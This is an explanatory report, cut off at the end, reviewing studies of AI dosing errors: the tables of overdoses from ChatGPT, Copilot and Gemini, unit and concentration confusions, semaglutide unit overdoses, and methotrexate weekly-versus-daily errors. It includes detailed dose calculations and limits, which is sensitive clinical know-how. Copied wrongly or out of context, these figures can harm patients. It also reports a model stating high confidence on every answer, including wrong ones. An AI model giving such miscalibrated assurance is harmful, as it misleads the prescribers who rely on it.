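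Some of the factual errors would change a dose directly. Models gave wrong target levels, and some wrote that an interacting drug lowers tacrolimus levels when it actually raises them. A doctor who believed this might increase the tacrolimus dose when the patient needed a smaller one.

There is serious doubt about these numbers because Kudaş's limitations section describes GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 as "simulated next-generation models", although OpenAI had released both by the end of November 2025. The phrase may be careless, but if it is accurate, the answers attributed to those two models did not come from them. Kudaş also doesn't give version numbers for Gemini or Claude, so nobody could repeat the test exactly.

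Models may fail to apply even real knowledge of this kind to patients. Chen and colleagues point out in the RxEval paper that GPT-4o answers more than 89% of questions correctly on MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, but scored an F1 of 58.9 when choosing orders for real hospital patients. The two scores use different scales, so the gap is hard to interpret. Models with extra training on medical text gained at most 2.2 points on RxEval, which is stronger evidence because that training should have helped more if missing facts had been the main problem. However, RxEval mostly tests the choice of drug, so it provides only indirect evidence about doses.

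### Rules in the prompt

*Don't stop the heart*, a June 2026 preprint on potassium replacement, is the clearest attempt to separate missing rules from other causes of wrong doses. Hospital staff correct low potassium every day. Low potassium can disturb the heartbeat, but too much can cause a fatal heart rhythm.

A panel of clinicians wrote 20 cases and a set of dosing rules. GPT-5-chat worked through each case three times with the rules and three times without them. For every case, it had to give a target potassium level, a dose, a route, a schedule for repeat blood tests and any other treatment needed at the same time. It also had to rate its own confidence and the case's difficulty.

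Supplying the rules reduced the model's errors from 165 to 104, a 37% drop, and raised its average accuracy from 45% to 65%. These figures are consistent with 300 graded answers in each condition (20 cases, three runs and five clinical questions). The remaining errors were also less harmful on average. A lack of rules explains part of the problem, but the model still got about a third of its answers wrong when it had them. Dosing and the accompanying treatments caused the most errors in both conditions.

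GPT-5-chat rated about four fifths of the cases as highly complex but reported high confidence in every answer, right or wrong. A prescriber therefore could not have used its stated confidence to decide which doses to check.

Some of the 104 remaining errors may be matters of opinion. When 54 outside clinicians reviewed the cases, they agreed strongly or somewhat with the panel's recommended treatment only 66.8% of the time. This figure can't be compared with the model's 65%, because the clinicians were judging the panel's answers while the model was writing its own. Nobody graded the clinicians on the same cases, so the study can't show whether a doctor would have done better. GPT-5-chat dates from 2025, and newer models may follow such rules more reliably.

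### Kidney function and long medication lists

A study at Leipzig University used real patients but gave the chatbots only a small part of their records. Bertsche and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, used the discharge medicines of 100 patients from a geriatric hospital, who took an average of 11.4 drugs each. In October 2024 they asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Microsoft Copilot, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Scite, a research assistant, whether any doses needed to change because of the patient's kidney function. They asked each question in German and English and repeated it eight days later, which produced 1,600 answers.

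One prompt described a patient with a filtration rate of 62 mL/min who was taking aspirin, ramipril, atorvastatin, pantoprazole and metamizole, and it gave the dose and frequency of each drug. Because the prompt stated the filtration rate directly, a chatbot was very unlikely to overlook it, though it might in a long hospital record.

A pharmacist scored each answer out of 21 points. ChatGPT did best, with a median of 76.2% in English, and Gemini did worst, with 42.9% in German. As kidney function got worse, scores fell for ChatGPT, Copilot and Scite (correlations between −0.22 and −0.36), and the possible harm from following the advice rose (correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5), though it stayed mild on average. Longer medication lists had less effect on quality, with only Scite's overall score falling clearly.

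The total score is a poor guide to how many doses were wrong. Correct and precise doses account for 8 of the 21 points and references for another 8, so an answer with every dose right and no references could score at most 62%. On the two dosing items alone, ChatGPT always averaged above 70% in English, even for patients with the weakest kidneys. The study included only eight patients with severely reduced kidney function and none with kidney failure, so it provides little evidence about the patients for whom dose changes matter most.

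The pharmacist who scored the answers knew which chatbot had written each one, which could have influenced the marks. Bertsche and colleagues may also have misidentified the ChatGPT version, because the one they name is dated November 2024, after the tests ended.

Bertsche and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that omitted body weight, the reason for each drug and whether the kidney problem was new or long-standing. They wanted to keep the cases comparable and imitate the short questions that busy doctors type. As a result, some questions had no single right answer. For example, a chatbot could not have worked out the 82-year-old woman's enoxaparin dose from her filtration rate without also asking for her weight and whether she had a clot.

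When the researchers repeated the questions on a second date, the overall scores hardly changed. But for patients on 10 to 14 drugs, the dose accuracy of Gemini's English answers differed significantly between the two dates.

### Adjustments that reduce a maximum

Local anaesthetics numb part of the body, but too much in the blood can cause seizures and stop the heart. Before an injection, an anaesthetist works out the largest safe dose for the patient. In June 2024, Suppan, Fubini and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT-4, Copilot and Gemini 1.0 could do this for ten invented patients, running each case once (*Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2025).

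The reference doses follow strict rules, which base the dose limit on the smallest of the patient's actual weight, ideal weight and 70 kg. The limit then falls by 20% if the patient has one risk factor and by 30% if the patient has two or more. Risk factors include an age of 70 or more, pregnancy, heart failure, poor kidney function and drugs that slow the breakdown of the anaesthetic.

Suppose a 75-year-old woman with weak kidneys weighs 80 kg, her ideal weight is 55 kg, and the drug's limit is 3 mg/kg. Based on her actual weight alone, the maximum dose is 240 mg. Under the full rules, it is 55 × 3 × 0.7, or about 116 mg, less than half as much.

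These are the doses that the models gave. "None" means that the model did not commit itself to a number.

| Anaesthetic | Mixed with another? | Safe maximum | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ropivacaine | No | 165 mg | 165 | 165 | 150 |
| Levobupivacaine | Yes | 9 mL | 20.6 | 10 | 15 |
| Lidocaine | Yes | 40 mg | 270 | 270 | None |
| Levobupivacaine | No | 18 mL | 21 | 28 | None |
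| Levobupivacaine | No | 110 mg | 240 | 240 | None |
| Ropivacaine | Yes | 18 mL | 64 | None | None |
| Levobupivacaine | No | 82.5 mg | 120 | 150 | None |
| Lidocaine | Yes | 6 mL | 33.75 | 33.75 | 18.75 |
| Ropivacaine | No | 123.75 mg | 270 | 33.75 | None |
| Ropivacaine | No | 29 mL | 48 | 16 | None |

ChatGPT exceeded the maximum dose in nine of the ten cases. Copilot gave a dose in nine cases and exceeded the maximum in six of them. Gemini gave only three doses, two of them too high, and otherwise recommended consulting a specialist.

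The worst overdoses were for mixtures of anaesthetics. When doctors combine two anaesthetics, their toxic effects add up, so the more a patient receives of one, the less they can safely receive of the other. ChatGPT's unsafe doses averaged 73% above the limit for single drugs and 355% above it for mixtures, which is more than four times the safe amount. In one case, both ChatGPT and Copilot gave 270 mg as the dose of lidocaine when the limit was 40 mg.

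The number of single-drug doses that count as overdoses depends on how the maximum dose is calculated. Many clinicians simply multiply the per-kilogram limit by the patient's actual weight. By that method, ChatGPT's doses were too high for 40% of the patients, compared with 90% under the stricter rules, and Copilot's for 33%, compared with 67%. Some of the "unsafe" answers were therefore doses that a practising anaesthetist might also have reached. Suppan and colleagues argue for the stricter rules because several of the patients had conditions that slow the removal of the drug. The two mixture doses that Gemini gave were unsafe by every method.

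The study counted only overdoses as unsafe. Copilot recommended 33.75 mg of ropivacaine for a patient who could safely have had almost 124 mg, and the study classed this answer as safe, although the dose may well be too low to numb the area for surgery.

In answers to general questions, the models had described how age, illness and other drugs should affect the dose, but they applied these principles inconsistently to the ten patients. Two anaesthetists who reviewed the answers rated ChatGPT "good" on kidney problems and "poor" on height and weight. Arithmetic and missing knowledge therefore don't fully explain the errors. A model that can state a rule when asked may still leave it out of a calculation a few questions later, and a clinician who tested the model only with general questions would not notice.

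### Tools that search medical sources

OpenEvidence, a search tool for health professionals, uses retrieval to draw its answers from medical journals and guidelines. Its maker claims that almost two thirds of US physicians use it. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) describes a study in which Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found mistakes in the tool's dosing recommendations for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. When they asked about managing miscarriage, the tool summarised research that did not apply to the question.

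*Article of Interest* (2026), a blog post congratulating one of the researchers, Paije Wilson, adds that the team asked OpenEvidence specific questions about drug treatment and checked its summaries against the sources. Earlier research had mostly overlooked errors in such summaries. A search tool can find a sound article and still misreport it or apply it to the wrong kind of patient. Either mistake could put a wrong dose next to a genuine citation, and a busy doctor may be less likely to question a dose that comes with a reference.

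Examples like these show that serious errors happen, but not how often. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) summarises a study by Surbaugh and Moeller of four tools' advice on long-acting antipsychotic injections. OpenEvidence gave correct dosing advice 95% of the time, with one wrong answer, compared with 40% for ChatGPT, a general chatbot. Most of the errors across the four tools concerned patients who had missed an injection, where the right dose depends on what the patient has already received.

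In a study by Ipema and colleagues, also summarised by Pharmacy Times, five chatbots answered a broader set of 30 questions that drug information pharmacists had already answered. The pharmacists' answers still scored significantly higher than those of any chatbot. OpenEvidence scored highest among the chatbots, at 17.8 out of 25, followed by ChatGPT at 15.7.

Evidence on the models of late 2026 comes partly from companies with products to sell. Hughes (2026) reports in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* that Doximity released research in October in which its new dose verification tool outperformed general-purpose models. Doximity competes with the makers of those models for doctors' attention, so an independent test with published questions and answers would be more convincing.

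## Confused units, concentrations and product forms

A model can work out the right dose for a patient and still write it in the wrong unit, or match it to a product that contains a different amount of drug. Some of these mistakes change the dose by a fixed factor, while the effect of others depends on which bottle or tablet the patient gets.

| Confusion | Example | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
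| Milligrams and micrograms | Writing 50 mg of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, for 50 micrograms | 1,000-fold |
| Decimal point | Writing 5 mg for 0.5 mg | Tenfold |
| Milligrams and millilitres | Giving 5 mL for 5 mg, from a liquid with 80 mg in each mL | 80-fold here; in general, the number of milligrams per mL |
| Units and millilitres | Giving 4 mL of standard insulin for 4 units | 100-fold, because each mL contains 100 units |
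| Per day and per dose | Giving a whole day's amount at each of two doses | Twofold here; in general, the number of doses per day |
| Percentage solution | Taking 1% lidocaine to contain 1 mg per mL | Tenfold, because it contains 10 mg per mL |
| Salt and base | Taking 500 mg of chloroquine phosphate to contain 500 mg of chloroquine | About 1.7-fold, because it contains 300 mg |
| Immediate and extended release | Giving immediate-release tablets on a schedule meant for extended-release ones | No fixed number |

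A smaller dosing error can be more likely to reach the patient than a larger one. To fill a mistaken order for 50 mg of levothyroxine, a pharmacist would need 500 tablets of 100 micrograms, and would presumably call the prescriber first. A tenfold insulin error is much easier to carry out. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada describes an order for "6u" of insulin that someone read as "60". The patient received 60 units, an amount that fits in one ordinary insulin syringe.

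Percentages cause trouble because they have to be converted to mg per mL to work out a volume. A 1% solution contains 1 g of drug per 100 mL, or 10 mg per mL. One patient in the local anaesthetic study by Suppan and colleagues could safely have 40 mg of lidocaine, which is 4 mL of a 1% solution. A model that took 1% to mean 1 mg per mL would order 40 mL, which contains 400 mg.

Manufacturers often combine a drug with another chemical, forming a salt, to make it stable or easier to dissolve. The salt weighs more than the drug alone (the base). Some labels give the weight of the salt and others the weight of the base, so an order for "chloroquine 500 mg" is ambiguous unless it specifies which.

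An immediate-release tablet releases its drug soon after the patient swallows it, while an extended-release tablet releases a larger amount over 12 or 24 hours. If a patient takes immediate-release tablets on a twice-daily schedule meant for the extended-release product, the drug may wear off between doses. If a patient crushes an extended-release tablet, many hours' worth of drug can enter the blood at once. The two products often share a drug name, and their orders may differ only by two letters, such as "SR" or "XL".

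### A child's dose of amoxicillin

Suppose a doctor wants a 12 kg child to have amoxicillin at 90 mg/kg/day in two doses, and the pharmacy has a suspension with 400 mg in 5 mL, or 80 mg per mL. The calculation has three steps:

12 kg × 90 mg/kg/day = 1,080 mg per day

1,080 mg ÷ 2 = 540 mg per dose

540 mg ÷ 80 mg/mL = 6.75 mL per dose

A child may need 1,080 mg of a liquid medicine per day, split into two doses. If the bottle contains 400 mg in 5 mL, each dose is 6.75 mL. A model that reads "per day" as "per dose" doesn't divide the daily amount and orders 13.5 mL twice a day, which is double the correct dose. A model can also assume the wrong concentration. If the bottle contains 250 mg in 5 mL, the child needs 10.8 mL per dose, and 6.75 mL is too little.

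| Mistake | Volume, twice a day | Amoxicillin per dose | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.75 mL | 540 mg | 90 mg/kg |
| "Per day" read as "per dose" | 13.5 mL | 1,080 mg | 180 mg/kg |
| Directions for the 400 mg bottle, child gets the 250 mg bottle | 6.75 mL | 337.5 mg | 56 mg/kg |
| Directions for the 250 mg bottle, child gets the 400 mg bottle | 10.8 mL | 864 mg | 144 mg/kg |
| "Per day" read as "per dose", and the 250 mg bottle instead of the 400 mg one | 13.5 mL | 675 mg | 113 mg/kg |

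None of these volumes would look strange on a child's medicine label. Making both mistakes brings the dose closer to the correct one than making either alone, because they partly cancel out. A double dose of amoxicillin would probably cause nothing worse than an upset stomach in a healthy child, but the same mistake with a drug such as digoxin or morphine could be fatal.

The parent sees only the number of millilitres. A pharmacist checking that number needs the concentration as well as the child's weight and the dosing rule, because "amoxicillin 6.75 mL twice a day" is correct for only one of the two concentrations.

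Some models leave out the dose calculation. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which proposes a way for hospitals to review failures of clinical AI, includes an example in which a doctor asked Claude Opus 4.7 about a 17 kg boy with an ear infection. The model recommended amoxicillin "at standard dosing for 10 days". The expected answer was 80–90 mg/kg/day in two doses, or about 1,360 to 1,530 mg a day. Doctors also use amoxicillin at about half that rate for some infections, so a reader could easily take "standard" to mean the lower dose. Because the answer includes a duration, it looks more complete than a drug name alone, but the doctor still has to work out the dose, which is the hardest part.

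### Notation that people misread

Even a correct dose can become a wrong one if the reader misreads it. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices collects reports of medication errors and publishes a list of abbreviations and number formats that have contributed to them. These are some of the entries that ISMP (2024) advises people to avoid on paper, on labels and on screens:

| Avoid | What can happen | Write instead |
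|---|---|---|
| 1.0 mg | The reader misses the decimal point and sees 10 mg | 1 mg |
| .5 mg | The reader misses the decimal point and sees 5 mg | 0.5 mg |
| 4U or 4u | The letter looks like a 0 or a 4, giving 40 or 44 | 4 units |
| µg | It looks like mg | mcg |
| 10mg | The "m" looks like one or two zeros | 10 mg |
| 100000 units | The reader miscounts the zeros | 100,000 units |
| Epinephrine 1:1,000 | The reader mistakes the strength | Epinephrine 1 mg per mL |
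| tsp | It looks like tbsp, a tablespoon, which is three times as much | The volume in mL |

According to ISMP Canada's *List of Dangerous Abbreviations*, misreading µg as mg causes a 1,000-fold error, and overlooking a decimal point causes a tenfold error.

ISMP marks the entries that matter mostly in handwriting. The entries on zeros, "U" and "µg" are unmarked, so their advice applies equally to text from a model. ISMP notes that its rule about commas works only in some countries. Many Europeans use a comma as the decimal point and could read "1,500 mg" as one and a half milligrams.

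*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) cites a 2016 experiment in which 84.4% of caregivers made a dosing error. It also cites advice from the American Academy of Pediatrics to use only metric units, not teaspoons, in directions for patients. This advice concerns medicines that parents measure at home.

Language models learn to write orders from text written by people, who have long broken these rules. If the training data contain many notes with "10U" or "5.0 mg", a model is likely to write those strings in its own orders. The Joint Commission's *Official "Do Not Use" List*, which US hospitals must follow to keep the commission's accreditation, bans trailing zeros in medication orders but allows them in laboratory results, where "4.0" shows the precision of the measurement. A model trained on hospital records will be trained on notes that contain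 both a potassium of 4.0 and a dose of 4 mg, and has to learn that the trailing zero belongs only in the lab result.

A calculator can introduce the same fault. In the programming language Python, dividing 1,080 by 2 gives "540.0". If a model copies that result into an order for the 12 kg child, the arithmetic is correct but the order contains a forbidden trailing zero. A reader who missed the decimal point would read the dose as 5,400 mg.

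### Compounded semaglutide

Writing "units" in full doesn't help if the reader doesn't know how much drug a unit contains. A unit of insulin is a fixed amount of drug. But people also use insulin syringes to draw up other medicines, and then a "unit" means 0.01 mL of liquid, and the amount of drug in it depends on the concentration in the vial.

This confusion has injured people taking semaglutide, a weekly injection for diabetes and weight loss. The approved injections come in pens with standard concentrations, but compounding pharmacies, which prepare medicines themselves, have also sold semaglutide in vials of various strengths. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned about overdoses from these products in July 2024, according to the medical news site Healio (2024). In most of the reports the FDA described, patients drew up too much, typically five to 20 times the intended dose.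 Some patients instructed to take 5 units took 50. Many had never injected themselves before, and some had received syringes far larger than the dose required.

Health professionals made mistakes too. One meant to prescribe 0.25 mg, which was 5 units, but wrote 25 units. The vial must have contained 5 mg per mL, so the patient received 1.25 mg and vomited severely. The prescriber may have confused 0.25 mg with 0.25 mL, which is 25 units, but the FDA doesn't explain the error. Another prescriber ordered 20 units instead of 2 for three patients. One patient who worked in health care recalculated their own dose and took ten times too much.

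Some patients needed hospital treatment, and the reported harms included fainting, acute pancreatitis and gallstones. Semaglutide has a half-life of about a week, so the effects of an overdose can last a long time. The FDA's reports can't show how common these errors were, because nobody knows how many people used the vials correctly. The agency doesn't mention a language model in any of the cases. FDA (2025) repeated the warning in a later statement on unapproved weight-loss drugs, under a heading that also named tirzepatide, a similar medicine.

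One patient struggled to get clear instructions from the telemedicine provider who had prescribed the drug, searched online for advice and took five times the intended dose. Today that person might well ask a chatbot how many units make 0.25 mg. The answer is 10 units if the vial contains 2.5 mg per mL, 5 units at 5 mg per mL and 2.5 units at 10 mg per mL. Any number a model gives without the concentration is a guess, so it should first ask what concentration is printed on the label.

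The FDA had also received reports that some compounders might be using salt forms of semaglutide, semaglutide sodium or semaglutide acetate. It regards these as different active ingredients from the base in the approved products. Adjusting the dose for the salt's extra weight would not show whether the product was safe.

### GPT-4o on products and order sentences

An order also has to match a product a pharmacy can supply. In summer 2025, a team of pharmacists and computer scientists, Henry, Xu and colleagues, tested GPT-4o on this and two related tasks (*Large language models management of medications*). They first gave the model 290 drug names, one at a time, and asked for every strength and form sold in the United States. They compared its lists with Lexidrug, a commercial drug reference.

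GPT-4o gave a complete and correct list of products for 138 drugs, or 47.6% (49% in the paper's abstract). On average, each list left out 1.23 real products and included 1.14 that don't exist. The model averaged 0.79 errors for drugs with fewer than five products and 6.08 for those with more than ten.

Some of Henry and colleagues' counts don't add up. They report that GPT-4o correctly named 1,369 of 2,088 products, which would leave 719 missing, but they count only 358 as missing. GPT-4o's lists had 2,057 entries, so the share that were wrong is either 16%, if only the 330 products they counted as invented are wrong, or 33%, if every entry they did not count as correct is wrong.

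Listing every product is harder than writing an order, which needs only one. It matters little to a prescriber if the model omits an option such as a chewable tablet. An invented product can do more harm, because the dose and directions may depend on a strength that no pharmacy stocks, and someone then has to rework them for a real product.

In the second test, the researchers gave GPT-4o five worked examples and then 38 more drug names, and asked for a short order sentence and a clearer version of it for each drug. Two pharmacists checked the results. Of the 38 orders, 25 (65.8%) had no medication or abbreviation error. Six had a medication error and eight had an abbreviation error, including one with both. With so few drugs, the true rate of error-free orders could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 79%.

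These are the six drug errors:

| Drug | What GPT-4o wrote | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bupropion | 150 mg twice daily | Right for sustained-release tablets, but the order doesn't specify them, and immediate-release tablets don't come in 150 mg |
| Diltiazem | 60 mg twice daily | Right for a 12-hour extended-release product, but immediate-release diltiazem needs four doses a day |
| Diphenoxylate/atropine | 5 mg/0.05 mg, one tablet | Each tablet contains half of that, so the dose is two tablets; the order also omits the reason for taking it |
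| Latanoprost | One drop at bedtime | No strength; it should be 0.005% |
| Fluticasone/salmeterol | One puff twice daily | The product is an inhaled powder, so the order should say "one inhalation" |
| Hydralazine | 25 mg twice daily | Too few doses a day |

Five of the six errors, all but the hydralazine one, concern the product. The bupropion order gives a dose and frequency that are correct for a real tablet, but two missing letters make it wrong. "Puff" is a much milder error, although a patient who expects a spray may use the inhaler incorrectly.

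The abbreviations included "OU" (both eyes), which ISMP warns can look like the abbreviation for each ear, and "SC" (injection under the skin), which can look like "SL" (under the tongue). GPT-4o also wrote "QIDAC", apparently meaning four times a day with meals, although few people eat four meals a day. But Henry and colleagues had asked for an abbreviated version and supplied abbreviated examples, so these errors may be less common when a model can write in full words.

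The model wrote the orders without a specific patient, so the pharmacists could judge only whether each order was normal for the drug. An order that passed this test could still be wrong for someone with poor kidney function.

The third test was about drug interactions, which can also be a problem in a plain drug list. The researchers gave GPT-4o 83 lists of three to six medicines and asked it five times whether each contained an interaction. It was right 54.7% of the time from memory and 69.2% with web search. On the 24 lists with no interaction, however, web search lowered its median score from 100% to 40%, because it reported interactions that the reference database did not list. GPT-4o was already an old model when they tested it, and the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

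*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) also reports mistakes about products, made by a system that reviewed real patients' medicines for British general practice. In three cases the system mistook Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, for a blood thinner, a different type of heart drug and an opioid. It also repeatedly treated creams and other skin products as if they carried the same risks as tablets, although much less of the drug reaches the blood through the skin. Factual errors of all kinds made up only 14% of the system's failures. The evaluators suggest that automatically checking an official product database could prevent mistakes about what a brand contains.

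### Unit errors in newer models

No published test appears to isolate unit errors in drug orders written by newer models. *Can I Take Another Dose?* tests GPT-5.6 Terra, but its questions cover adult doses of two painkillers and have no category for unit conversion. The closest evidence comes from tests of general arithmetic and medical formulas.

Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, gave five open-weight systems 1,000 word problems twice, once in ordinary units and once with the quantities converted to a smaller unit, such as 200 cm instead of 2 m. Both versions asked for the answer in the original unit. Mistral Small 4 fell from 98.0% correct to 69.9%, and 265 of its wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten. In a drug order, such errors would be tenfold, hundredfold or thousandfold. Among the other systems, three versions of Qwen3.5 did no worse with the converted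 units, and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 99.7% to 97.1%.

Atta-Duncan ran a compressed copy of Mistral Small 4 with reasoning turned off, so the full model might do better if it could work through the conversion first. The errors were also concentrated in two types of problem. Still, the result shows that a model can be nearly perfect on a calculation and fail almost a third of the time when only the units change. A dosing test that always supplies convenient units would miss these errors.

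Hospital notes often leave out units. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) tested 17 models on numbers from MIMIC-IV patient records, presenting the same information in different formats. Abbreviations and missing units could make the models substantially less accurate, and the paper advises clinicians to write units explicitly.

A unit error in a lab result can also lead to a wrong dose. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) treat unit conversion as a separate type of error in medical calculations. In their example, a model takes a creatinine of 134 µmol/L, the unit many countries use, and enters it into a formula as 134 mg/dL instead of about 1.5 mg/dL. In the Cockcroft-Gault formula, this mistake would make the estimate of kidney function almost 90 times too low, and the model might drastically cut the dose or reject a suitable drug.

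Wang and colleagues also found that grading only the final number had hidden many errors. When they checked the formula, the values and the arithmetic separately, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Part of the drop may come from stricter rounding, because the older method accepted answers within 5% of the right one.

Letting a model calculate with code doesn't necessarily prevent unit errors. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, had Qwen2.5 models write short Python programs for medical formulas instead of doing the arithmetic themselves. With the formula and the correct patient values supplied, this raised the larger model's accuracy from 83.5% to 90.5%. In some of the remaining errors, the model made up a unit conversion for a value that didn't need converting, and the program carried it out exactly.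 Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and the researchers tested it only on English-language cases with US conventions. They expect lab values in mmol/L to create more opportunities for the same error.

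## Wrong frequency, timing and duration

A patient can take the right amount of the right drug each time and still be harmed because the doses are too close together or continue for too long. A pharmacist who looks at a single dose will see a normal amount. The mistake appears only when someone adds up the total for the day, the week or the course.

### Weekly methotrexate taken every day

For arthritis or psoriasis, patients usually take 7.5 to 25 mg of methotrexate once a week. The drug interferes with how cells use folic acid and does the most damage to cells that divide quickly, such as those in the bone marrow, the skin and the lining of the mouth. A week between doses gives these cells time to recover. Very few medicines are taken weekly, so people who write, copy or read the order easily turn "weekly" into "daily".

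*Call to Action* (Institute for Safe Medication Practices, 2018) describes the death of an elderly man with rheumatoid arthritis who took 2.5 mg of methotrexate twice a week. When he was admitted to hospital with kidney failure, the doctor noticed that the drug was missing from his list of home medicines and added it as 2.5 mg twice a day, which raised his weekly dose from 5 mg to 35 mg. A pharmacist noticed the daily order but only told the doctor to put it on the hospital's chemotherapy form. A second pharmacist talked to the patient, realised the mistake and corrected the order.

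Nobody corrected the list of home medicines, and at discharge the doctor copied the wrong entry into the orders for a nursing facility. The man took methotrexate twice a day there for more than a week. He returned to hospital with a very low white blood cell count and an inflamed mouth, and died there about a week later.

Each dose he took was one 2.5 mg tablet, the same as at home. A dose-range check, a software rule that compares an ordered dose with stored limits, would have passed it unless it also counted doses per week. Larger doses may set off an alert, but staff can sometimes override it. Pharmacy Times' *Implement Strategies Now to Prevent Patient Death From Accidental Daily Methotrexate Dosing* describes a case in which a prescription for 20 mg a week apparently reached the pharmacy as 20 mg a day. The pharmacist was able to bypass a high-dose alert, and the patient died after taking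 100 mg in a week.

Prescribers can also find the wrong frequency in a reference work. In 2015 an Australian doctor prescribed daily methotrexate for psoriasis, according to the Pharmacy Board of Australia's *Tribunal reprimands pharmacist for unsafe dispensing* (2021). The pharmacist phoned him and said the dose could be lethal. He replied that he had checked it in a standard drug reference and that the course would last only five days. She dispensed the methotrexate, and the patient died.

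*Morbidity and mortality review of methotrexate* (Brown, Cairns and Wright, 2018) appears to describe the same case. The dose was 5 mg a day, so the whole course came to 25 mg, which some patients take as a single weekly dose. Neither the doctor nor the pharmacist knew that the man also had chronic kidney failure. The kidneys clear methotrexate, so his illness probably explains much of the harm. The paper lists outdated product information among the causes, and a model that retrieved the same entry could repeat the mistake and cite the entry as its source.

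A model trained on published text about methotrexate could write either of two dosing schedules, because that text is still inconsistent. US labels used to include the option of splitting the weekly dose into parts taken 12 hours apart. The FDA removed that option in 2019, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Methotrexate, Oral & Wrong Frequency Dosing Errors*. Yet a page for patients, *Even Low-Dose Methotrexate Can Cause Harm or Death If Taken Daily* (2024), still describes the split dose as a common way to start, and only later mentions the FDA's advice to take the weekly dose all at once.

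The same page describes a woman who was prescribed 15 mg once a week by her doctor, but whose label read "daily". She asked for a refill three weeks after collecting a three-month supply, and spent several weeks in hospital. The supply held about 13 doses, too few for three months of daily use, so comparing the quantity with the directions would have exposed the error. A model that writes the whole order could remove this mismatch. If it wrongly writes "daily" and calculates a three-month quantity from that, it will order about 90 doses, which is consistent with the directions.

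Nobody knows exactly how common these errors are. The Sentinel Initiative, an FDA monitoring programme, put the rate at 0.4% after checking charts at one large Californian health provider. *A decade of Australian methotrexate dosing errors* (Cairns, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reports seven deaths between 2000 and 2014 in which patients had mistakenly taken the drug daily for three to ten days in a row. Only one began with a prescribing error, and three began with pharmacists packing pill boxes wrongly. In older US reports cited in the paper, prescribers were responsible for 37% of more than 100 errors. None of these accounts mentions a language model, and a model that writes orders can directly affect only the prescribing errors.

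Naming the day of the week makes an order harder to misread. The UK medicines regulator's *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020) advises prescribers to write the day in full, as in "15 mg by mouth once a week, on Thursday". Pharmacy Times recommends avoiding Monday, because readers can mistake it for "morning".

### Other faults in a schedule

In each of these examples, a single dose would look normal.

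| Fault | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interval too short | Alendronate 70 mg, a weekly medicine for weak bones, ordered daily | The patient gets seven times the intended amount |
| Daily total too high | Acetaminophen (paracetamol) 1,000 mg every 6 hours, day and night | The total is 4,000 mg a day, but the US label for 500 mg caplets allows 3,000 mg |
| "As needed" without a limit | Ibuprofen 400 mg as needed for pain | Five doses between 07:00 and 23:00 make 2,000 mg, and the US over-the-counter limit is 1,200 mg |
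| No stop date | Ketorolac 10 mg every 6 hours, with no duration | The patient may continue past the US limit of five days, which exists because of bleeding and kidney damage |
| Taper left out | Prednisone 40 mg a day for two months, then nothing | The body may no longer make enough of its own steroid hormones, and the patient can become dangerously ill |
| Same ingredient twice | Acetaminophen 1,000 mg three times a day, plus a tablet of oxycodone with 325 mg of acetaminophen every 6 hours | The two orders together give 4,300 mg of acetaminophen a day |

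A missing taper is hard to spot because every line that is in the order may be correct. For some drugs, "as needed" is wrong even when the order sets a limit. The College of Pharmacists of British Columbia does not accept "take as needed" or "take as directed" for methotrexate.

To catch a duplicated ingredient, a model must add up doses across prescriptions and know which ones the patient is still following. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, a pregnant woman's record listed two prescriptions for the antidepressant venlafaxine, one for 150 mg twice a day and one for 225 mg once a day that had replaced it. According to the record, she was not taking them together, but the system added them up to 525 mg a day and recommended stopping both. Patients normally come off venlafaxine gradually, so the advice could have caused withdrawal symptoms as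 well as leaving her untreated.

Software can also attach a frequency or duration to the wrong drug, because "twice a day" or "3 days" would fit almost any line of a prescription. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes a phone-based system in which a small model reads prescriptions and a separate step checks its numbers against nearby text. Across three versions of the system, the checking step caused seven of the eight dosing errors on correctly named drugs. It changed atorvastatin from once to twice a day because of the nearby metformin line, and cetirizine from five days to three because of the azithromycin line.

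Many tests would not reveal how often a model makes timing errors. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025), which compares language models with pharmacists at reviewing prescriptions, puts wrong doses, intervals and durations in a single category. Pais and colleagues point out that a direction can score well on automatic measures of text similarity despite confusing "every 4 hours" with "every 12 hours", a threefold difference in the total daily dose. When they had people check the output of an early version of Claude, one direction included an extra bedtime dose of insulin, which could have been lethal.

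### The rolling 24-hour total

Tylenol Extra Strength is a US brand of acetaminophen in 500 mg caplets. Its label allows adults two caplets every 6 hours, but no more than six caplets, or 3,000 mg, in 24 hours unless a doctor directs otherwise. Two caplets every 6 hours would be four doses a day, but three doses reach the daily limit.

To check a dose at time T, add it to everything the person has taken in the preceding 24 hours:

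total at T = all doses after (T − 24 hours), up to and including T

Suppose someone who has not taken any acetaminophen recently starts at 08:00 and takes 1,000 mg each time.

| Proposed dose | Hours since the last dose | 24-hour total with this dose | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | – | 1,000 mg | Yes |
| 14:00 | 6 | 2,000 mg | Yes |
| 20:00 | 6 | 3,000 mg | Yes |
| 02:00 | 6 | 4,000 mg | No |
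| 08:00, after skipping 02:00 | 12 | 3,000 mg | Yes |

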